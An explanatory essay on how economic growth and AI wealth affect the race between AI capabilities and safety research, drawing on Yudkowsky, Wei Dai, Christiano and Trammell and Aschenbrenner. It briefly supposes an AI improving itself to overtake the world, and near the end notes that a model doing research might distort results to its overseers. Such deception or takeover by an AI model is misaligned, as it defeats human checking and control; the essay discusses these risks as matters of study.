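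Sergey Brin, who co-founded Google, retired but later went back to work. He stepped down as president of Alphabet, Google's parent company, in December 2019, when he was 46 and one of the richest people in the world. He has since said he planned to sit in cafés and study physics. But the pandemic closed the cafés, and he felt he was becoming less sharp.

By 2023 Sergey Brin was spending several days a week at Google's offices, working on its Gemini AI models. In February 2025 he told the Gemini staff that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity. That May, at Google's developer conference, he said that no computer scientist should be retired at such a time.

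Brin was too rich for a salary to bring him back, so his return suggests that a boom in AI can make the work more attractive while also making people rich enough to stop. Witt noticed the same thing at Nvidia. A boom in another industry would make programmers rich without making AI any more interesting to them. Microsoft had many rich employees in 2005 but, if the theory Bau passed on is right, less exciting work to keep them.

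Brin is not a typical retired programmer, though, because he could return to a company he partly controlled and immediately use its chips and staff. An engineer who left in 2019 with $5 million would have had to apply for a job and catch up on several years of progress.

### Combining retirement with autonomy

jimrandomh's two effects, more freedom to choose one's work and easier retirement, fit into one formula:

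L = N × (1 − r) × a

The number of top programmers working on AI depends on how many top programmers there are, what share of them have retired, and what share of the rest work on AI. Wealth makes it easier to retire, which raises the share who have retired. It also gives programmers more freedom to choose their work, which can change the share of the rest who work on AI. That share rises if the programmers who gain this freedom prefer AI to what they were doing before.

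The values in the table are all illustrative. The upper rows represent a time like 2013, when few top programmers worked on AI, and the lower rows represent a time when most of them do. N is 1,000 in every row.

| Situation | Retired (r) | Share of the rest in AI (a) | AI researchers (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few in AI, before a boom | 2% | 10% | 98 |
| Few in AI, after a boom | 5% | 12% | 114 |
| Most in AI, before a boom | 2% | 80% | 784 |
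| Most in AI, after a boom that leaves a unchanged | 5% | 80% | 760 |
| Most in AI, after a boom that draws in everyone else | 5% | 100% | 950 |

When few programmers work on AI, a small change in what people choose easily outweighs the extra retirements. The number of AI researchers stays the same if

new a = old a × (1 − old r) / (1 − new r)

which gives 10% × 0.98 / 0.95, or about 10.3%. After the boom, 950 programmers are still working. If a stayed at 10%, 95 of them would work on AI, so only three of the other 855 have to switch to make up for the retirements.

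When 80% already work on AI, a has to rise to about 82.5%, so 24 of the 190 programmers in other fields, or about one in eight, have to switch. To match the 16% gain in the upper rows, 152 of the 190 would have to switch. That many are unlikely to switch when AI is already among the best-paid work, and greater freedom may even lower a.

The formula also assumes that AI researchers retire at the same rate as other programmers. That was a reasonable simplification in 2013, but recent windfalls have gone disproportionately to people in AI. If all 30 extra retirements came from AI and nobody switched, L would fall from 784 to 754 instead of 760.

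A loss of this size would slow AI only slightly. Going from 784 to 760 researchers, a 3% fall, would reduce research by about 1.5% if people and compute had equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 1. A company whose staff grows 2.5-fold a year adds 3% in 12 days, though few of its recruits are top programmers, and AI agents can take over some of the work. The loss would be more serious if those who retired were unusually hard to replace. The largest windfalls go to early employees, who joined when the shares were cheap and have often spent the longest learning which experiments are worth running.

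## If growth speeds up AI, does that leave less time for safety?

If economic growth makes advanced AI arrive sooner, it leaves fewer years for safety research. But growth can also pay for more safety researchers and make each of them faster, so at least as much safety research might still get done by the time AI arrives. The outcome depends on whether safety research speeds up as much as capabilities research does, and nobody has measured this.

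### The serial-depth argument

In 2013 Yudkowsky described the future as a race between friendly AI, the aim of safety research, and unfriendly AI, whose goals are not good for humanity. He thought most capabilities research was leading towards unfriendly AI.

He expected safety research to have more serial depth than capabilities research, meaning more steps that must come one after another. Safety researchers would need a theory of how an AI system could rewrite itself without losing its goals, and a way to give it the right goals. He thought both problems required mathematical insights that build on each other. Capabilities researchers could divide their work among many teams, combine the results and make up for missing insight with computing power. If growth pays for more researchers and computers, capabilities research benefits more.

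A simple formula shows how this works:

years needed = D + W/n

D is the number of years needed for steps that must happen in order, W is the remaining work in researcher-years, and n is the number of researchers. Hiring more researchers reduces W/n but not D. This table uses invented figures and assumes that growth doubles the number of researchers in both fields.

| | D | W | Researchers before | Years needed | Researchers after | Years needed |
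|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 2 | 1,800 | 100 | 20 | 200 | 11 |
| Safety | 12 | 60 | 10 | 18 | 20 | 15 |

With the doubling, safety researchers finish four years after dangerous AI arrives instead of two years before, even though their field has grown just as fast.

Yudkowsky wanted to know whether a good person should turn down chances to help the economy grow. He did not want anyone to slow it deliberately, which he thought would be risky and achieve little. One commenter suspected that his premise was biased, since people may see their own work as a long chain of thought and other people's work as easy to divide.

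### Wei Dai's example

Wei Dai reached a similar conclusion without relying on serial depth. In his example, the 1,000 units of work that the world does at 10 a year produce dangerous AI, which arrives in 100 years if the economy does not grow. Safe AI takes 2,000 units and gets only 1 a year. If the economy grows by 5% a year and both kinds of work grow with it, the capabilities work done by year t is

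10 × (e^(0.05t) − 1) / 0.05

This reaches 1,000 when e^(0.05t) = 6, so the deadline is ln(6)/0.05, or about 36 years.

Safety researchers do a tenth as much work as capabilities researchers in every year of both worlds. So in both worlds, they have done 100 units of work when dangerous AI arrives, which is 5% of what they need. Growth makes dangerous AI arrive 64 years sooner but doesn't change the ratio of safety work to capabilities work.

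Wei Dai cared about those 64 years because something might change the ratio in that time. One commenter in the thread suggested that the change would probably come from the movement of people worried about AI, which was growing faster than the economy. Suppose the movement makes safety work grow by 10% a year on top of any economic growth.

| | No economic growth | 5% economic growth |
|---|---|---|
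| Dangerous AI arrives | Year 100 | Year 36 |
| Safety work done by then, if it only keeps pace with the economy | 100 units | 100 units |
| Safety work done by then, if it also grows 10% a year for its own reasons | All 2,000 units, by year 53 | 1,433 units |

In the last row, economic growth turns success into failure, but a small change in the assumptions would reverse this result. Another participant called the movement's growth the strongest single argument that economic growth might be bad, then pointed out that a stronger economy might also make the movement grow faster. If 5% economic growth raised the movement's growth from 10% to a little over 11% a year, safety researchers would finish just in time.

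### Would each researcher get more done?

Katja Grace accepted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but thought he had the effect of growth on serial work backwards. She argued that growth mostly makes each person more productive, so that one researcher can complete a series of steps that would otherwise have taken several people, each having to learn what the last one knew.

Wei Dai's figures show how much this could matter. Suppose all the growth comes from researchers working faster, including on steps that must happen in order. Over the 36 years, they would average 2.8 times their starting speed and get through the same 100 years' worth of steps. Those steps would then fit into one 40-year career instead of spanning two and a half.

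However, growth may not make people think faster. Grace's examples were self-driving cars and better lids for coffee cups, which save time that a researcher could spend thinking. Someone who thinks for 40 hours a week and saves four hours of driving can think for 10% longer, but no amount of saved time would let them think 2.8 times as much, or 112 hours a week. Grace acknowledged that growth could be harmful if it sped up other activities but not people's ability to think and prepare.

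Recent experience fits Yudkowsky's picture better in one respect. AI companies have expanded mainly by hiring more people and buying more chips, so many more researchers now work in parallel. But ordinary economic growth did little to cause this, and AI assistants have since begun to make individual researchers faster, as Grace supposed growth would.

### How does safety funding respond to growth?

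Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, thought Yudkowsky gave serial depth too much weight. He argued that mathematicians can explore new fields quickly, and that peer review and similar institutions already let them divide up work that seems to need a single mind. He thought it was more important to compare how strongly safety research and capabilities research each respond to income.

In Wei Dai's example both elasticities are 1. If safety work instead rose by 1.5% for each 1% rise in income, safety researchers would have done 183 units of work by the deadline, compared with 100 in a world without growth. If it rose by only 0.5%, they would have done 58. Cotton-Barratt leaned towards the higher figure, because capabilities research soon makes money, while safety research is a short-term luxury that a prosperous society can better afford. He also warned that safety research might not follow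 the general pattern while the movement behind it was growing so fast.

Some evidence from other fields supports him. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points to the rising share of income that societies spend on health and the sharp increase in research on alternative energy. Both suggest that people care more about safety as they get richer. But patients get most of the benefit of the health care they pay for, whereas safer AI benefits everyone, so a person who pays for it gets only a tiny share of the benefit. People may therefore underspend on AI safety however rich they are.

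For much of the past decade, funding for independent safety research also depended more on a few fortunes than on average income. Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders, got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook. In 2022 a new charity, the FTX Future Fund, began making large grants with money from a cryptocurrency exchange. It closed that November when the exchange collapsed, although the American economy was growing. With an elasticity of 1.5, a 10% larger economy would add about 15% to safety funding, but a single large donor arriving or leaving can easily change funding by more than that.

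### Christiano's chain of probabilities

Paul Christiano objected that the effect was far too small to matter, even if Yudkowsky was right about its direction. He divided the argument into five claims and gave none of them more than an even chance of being true.

| Claim | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| The future depends mainly on whether AI is friendly | At most 50% | 83–91% |
| AI will arrive quite soon, and relevant work has begun | At most 50% | Not needed |
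| The outcome depends mainly on having a theory of stable goals | At most 50% | 67–80%, together with the next claim |
| The main difficulty of that theory is its serial depth | At most 50% | See above |
| A 1% boost to the economy noticeably changes how researchers divide AI work | At most 50% | At least 91% that growth affects AI work |
| Whole argument | Below 1% | About 50–66%, if multiplied |

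Yudkowsky gave his figures as odds, such as 5 to 1, and did not multiply them himself. He accused Christiano of an "unpacking fallacy", which means making an event look improbable by listing many steps that supposedly have to happen and leaving out the other ways it could come about. A critic could have made a Moon landing look improbable in this way before 1969. Christiano replied that detailed predictions usually are improbable in advance, even though some of them come true.

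Given Christiano's estimate of the harm, their disagreement about probability makes little absolute difference. He guessed that, if the whole argument were true, a 1% boost to the economy for one year would make the future about 0.002% worse. With his 1% probability, the expected harm is 0.00002%. With a probability of 60%, it is 0.0012%, which is 60 times as large but still tiny. Yudkowsky could accept this and still conclude that growth is harmful overall, unless growth benefits the distant future more in some other way.

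Christiano thought that economic growth speeds up most of what people are trying to do, but speeds up wars and accidents less, and ageing and natural disasters not at all. A faster-growing world would therefore have fewer wars before it reaches any given technology. For example, if the risk of a major war is 0.5% a year, the chance of one before AI arrives is 39% if AI takes 100 years and 17% if it takes 36. He also expected faster growth to let people get more education over their lives, because ageing would not speed up.

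Yudkowsky asked how peace or education would lead to safer AI. Christiano suggested that better-educated people deciding whether to run a dangerous system would be more likely to delay it, and that leaders who were not at war would take fewer risks. Yudkowsky replied that they would have had less time for serial thought before facing that decision. Both men were considering processes that depend more on how much time passes than on how fast the economy grows. Yudkowsky stressed the helpful ones, such as slow thinking and the spread of concern about AI, while Christiano stressed the harmful ones, such as war.

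Yudkowsky also took seriously the possibility that one project's AI would improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Christiano thought this unlikely. If AI develops more gradually, governments and companies have more chances to correct mistakes, which makes peace and competent institutions more valuable.

### Do richer societies buy more safety?

In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 draft, Leopold Aschenbrenner based a theory of growth and catastrophe on the idea that safety is a luxury. He argued that the world may be in a "time of perils", when people are advanced enough to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. In *Securing posterity*, an essay in Works in Progress, he concluded that stopping growth would leave the world stuck at that level of risk until a nuclear war or environmental disaster eventually destroyed it.

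Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, presented a simpler version. They define an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. The hazard rate is the chance of such a catastrophe per year. If X is the total of the hazard rates over all future years, then

probability of survival = e^(−X)

They first consider risks that come from having a dangerous technology, such as nuclear weapons. If a stage of development carries a risk of 0.1% a year and lasts 50 years, it adds 0.05 to X. If faster growth gets the world through that stage in 25 years, the stage adds only 0.025. Faster growth can reduce risk in this way even if it doesn't make people more careful, but only if later stages eventually become very safe. Otherwise X grows without limit and catastrophe is certain however fast the economy grows.

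They then explain why later stages might be safer. In their example, the hazard rate is

δ = constant × A × x²

A is the level of technology, and x is the share of potential income that people consume instead of giving up for safety. Doubling A doubles the risk, while halving x cuts it to a quarter. When people become twice as rich, an extra dollar is worth about a third as much to them, but staying alive is worth more. A society therefore accepts new dangers for higher consumption while it is poor, then gives up consumption to reduce them once it is rich. As a result, risk first rises and then falls, as some economists say pollution does during industrial development.

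Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with an economy that grows by 2% a year and now faces a yearly risk of 0.1%. The risk begins to fall in about 25 years, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. If the economy jumped ten years ahead, that chance would rise by 0.7 percentage points. If the economy were only 10% larger, the chance would rise by about half as much. The risk eventually falls by only about 0.4% a year, so it takes roughly 170 years to halve.

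### Risk from the speed of development

Those results concern the danger of having a technology, but developing a new one can also be dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat this separately, with an exponent ζ (zeta) for how strongly the yearly risk depends on the speed of development. If development goes twice as fast, the yearly risk is multiplied by 2^ζ, but the risky period is half as long. Without any change in safety policy, total risk is therefore multiplied by

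2^ζ / 2 = 2^(ζ−1)

When ζ is 1, speed doesn't change total risk, because the world runs the same dangerous experiments sooner. Doubling the speed doubles total risk when ζ is 2 and reduces it by about 30% when ζ is 0.5. Yudkowsky in effect argues that ζ is above 1 for AI, because safety researchers need time that hiring cannot replace.

A good policy response can raise the threshold, because faster development gives a government more reason to act. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main example, once people have started to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration would reduce risk unless ζ was above 5. This result assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once, as monitoring sewage for new diseases can. It would not hold if every laboratory needed its own safety equipment, and they warn that other plausible models could give the opposite result.

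A later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. But faster growth raises the risk of development if that risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, according to a passage from the same version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026).

### Why the theory may not apply to AI

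AI may arrive too soon for society to become much richer and safer first. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's draft, riceissa, noted that its graphs covered hundreds of years and that faster growth seemed to raise the risk over the first hundred. Another reader, defending the draft, agreed that if AI comes within 50 to 100 years, "the long-term benefits never materialise", but still thought growth might help by making society more concerned about safety before AI arrived.

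In his reply, Trammell supposed that the current risk was 1% per century, mostly from existing dangers such as nuclear weapons, and that stopping growth would reduce it only to about 0.8%. Much larger estimates for this century mainly reflect the risk from technologies that do not exist yet. This is a good reason to doubt that stopping growth would make the world safe today, but it also means that most of the danger lies ahead and comes from particular technologies.

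The benefit of hurrying looks small if one of those technologies is dangerous enough. A commenter on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested that the argument breaks down when the peak of risk is very high, as it might be with AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a 75% chance of catastrophe as an example for a rapid transition to AI that surpasses the best human experts. That would add about 1.39 to X, while the ten-year jump in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example reduces X by only 0.011. If jumping ahead made the AI transition even 1% more dangerous, it would cancel the whole benefit.

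Competition could also stop rich societies from choosing safety. Carl Shulman, whose criticism appears in a discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, argued that countries may spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, no matter how much their citizens already consume. Growth does not remove that fear, and may give rival countries more to spend.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that actual policy may be far from the ideal they assume. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. They consider this figure too low for their purposes because it leaves out regulation and spending that also has other aims. Even so, a society that spends so little may not respond to growth as their ideal planner does.

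They also give an example in which faster growth makes catastrophe certain. In it, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, while dangerous technology advances with economic growth. Humanity can survive if technology advances slowly enough for safety to stay ahead, but if it advances too fast, the total risk over time grows without limit. This resembles Wei Dai's concern about losing calendar time, and it shows that the optimistic result depends on growth speeding up safety as well as danger.

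Even a planner who wants growth may not want AI to arrive quickly. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses similar assumptions about how people value extra consumption and finds that a planner would probably avoid transformative AI unless it was almost completely safe. A rich society might therefore welcome better medicine and cheaper energy while delaying AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their results are not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

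### What has changed since 2013

Safety research now depends heavily on compute. This weakens Yudkowsky's contrast between safety work, which he treated as mathematical, and capabilities work, which gains from raw computing power. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) lists three main kinds of safety research: making models pursue the goals their developers intend, finding out what happens inside them, and testing them. All three use the same chips as capabilities research and serving paying customers.

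In Gan's main scenario, an AI company gives half its compute to capabilities research and 5% to safety research, the same ten-to-one ratio that Wei Dai supposed. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. Giving safety a larger share of the company's compute makes safety knowledge grow faster, but increasing total compute without changing the shares does not.

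Under these assumptions, more compute leaves less time for safety. If the company had 10% more compute throughout, it would finish about half a month sooner, with about 3% less safety knowledge. This agrees with Yudkowsky's conclusion, but only because Gan's equation assumes that extra compute doesn't help safety researchers learn faster. If it did, the loss would be smaller or might disappear. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe.

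A deliberate delay could help much more than a weak economy. Because compute quadruples every year in Gan's scenario, a company could spend a year putting all its compute into safety, then follow its original capabilities schedule a year late with an eighth of its compute instead of half, leaving more for safety throughout. In one version of this plan, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. These figures rely on the AI Futures Project's judgements, but the plan works because compute keeps growing during the delay and the company gives safety a larger share of it. A recession would tend to slow the growth of compute and wouldn't itself make companies give safety a larger share.

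The funding of safety research has also changed since 2013, when it depended mostly on donations to small organisations. AI companies now pay for much of it, so the money for safety can rise with their revenue. But executives decide how much safety researchers get, so a company's growth does not guarantee that they will have the chips they need. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and said it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, even though the company's total compute was growing quickly.

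Yudkowsky also expected researchers to solve the hardest problems through theoretical work before anyone built dangerous AI. Much of today's safety research involves experiments on existing models, and some dangerous behaviour may appear only in more capable ones. Extra years before those models exist would then be less useful than he thought, though a few extra months afterwards may be more useful. Gan allows for safety research becoming more productive as AI improves, but notes that waiting for better models leaves the earlier ones less well protected.

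Automated researchers could change the argument most. Hiring more people can't shorten a chain of research steps that must be done in order, but an AI system that finishes a day's reasoning in an hour could, by making each step faster. Experiments would still take time, and people would have to check results that a model might have an incentive to distort. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development in August 2026, but that figure covers all research and development, so it doesn't show that safety research is speeding up as much as the rest.

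If AI systems become good at safety research before they become dangerous, the period in between is the most valuable time for safety work. Economic growth can make that period start and end earlier without shortening it. But growth does shorten it if companies spend the extra money mainly on more capabilities research once AI can do most of the work. Losing a few weeks at that point could mean losing a large amount of automated safety research.
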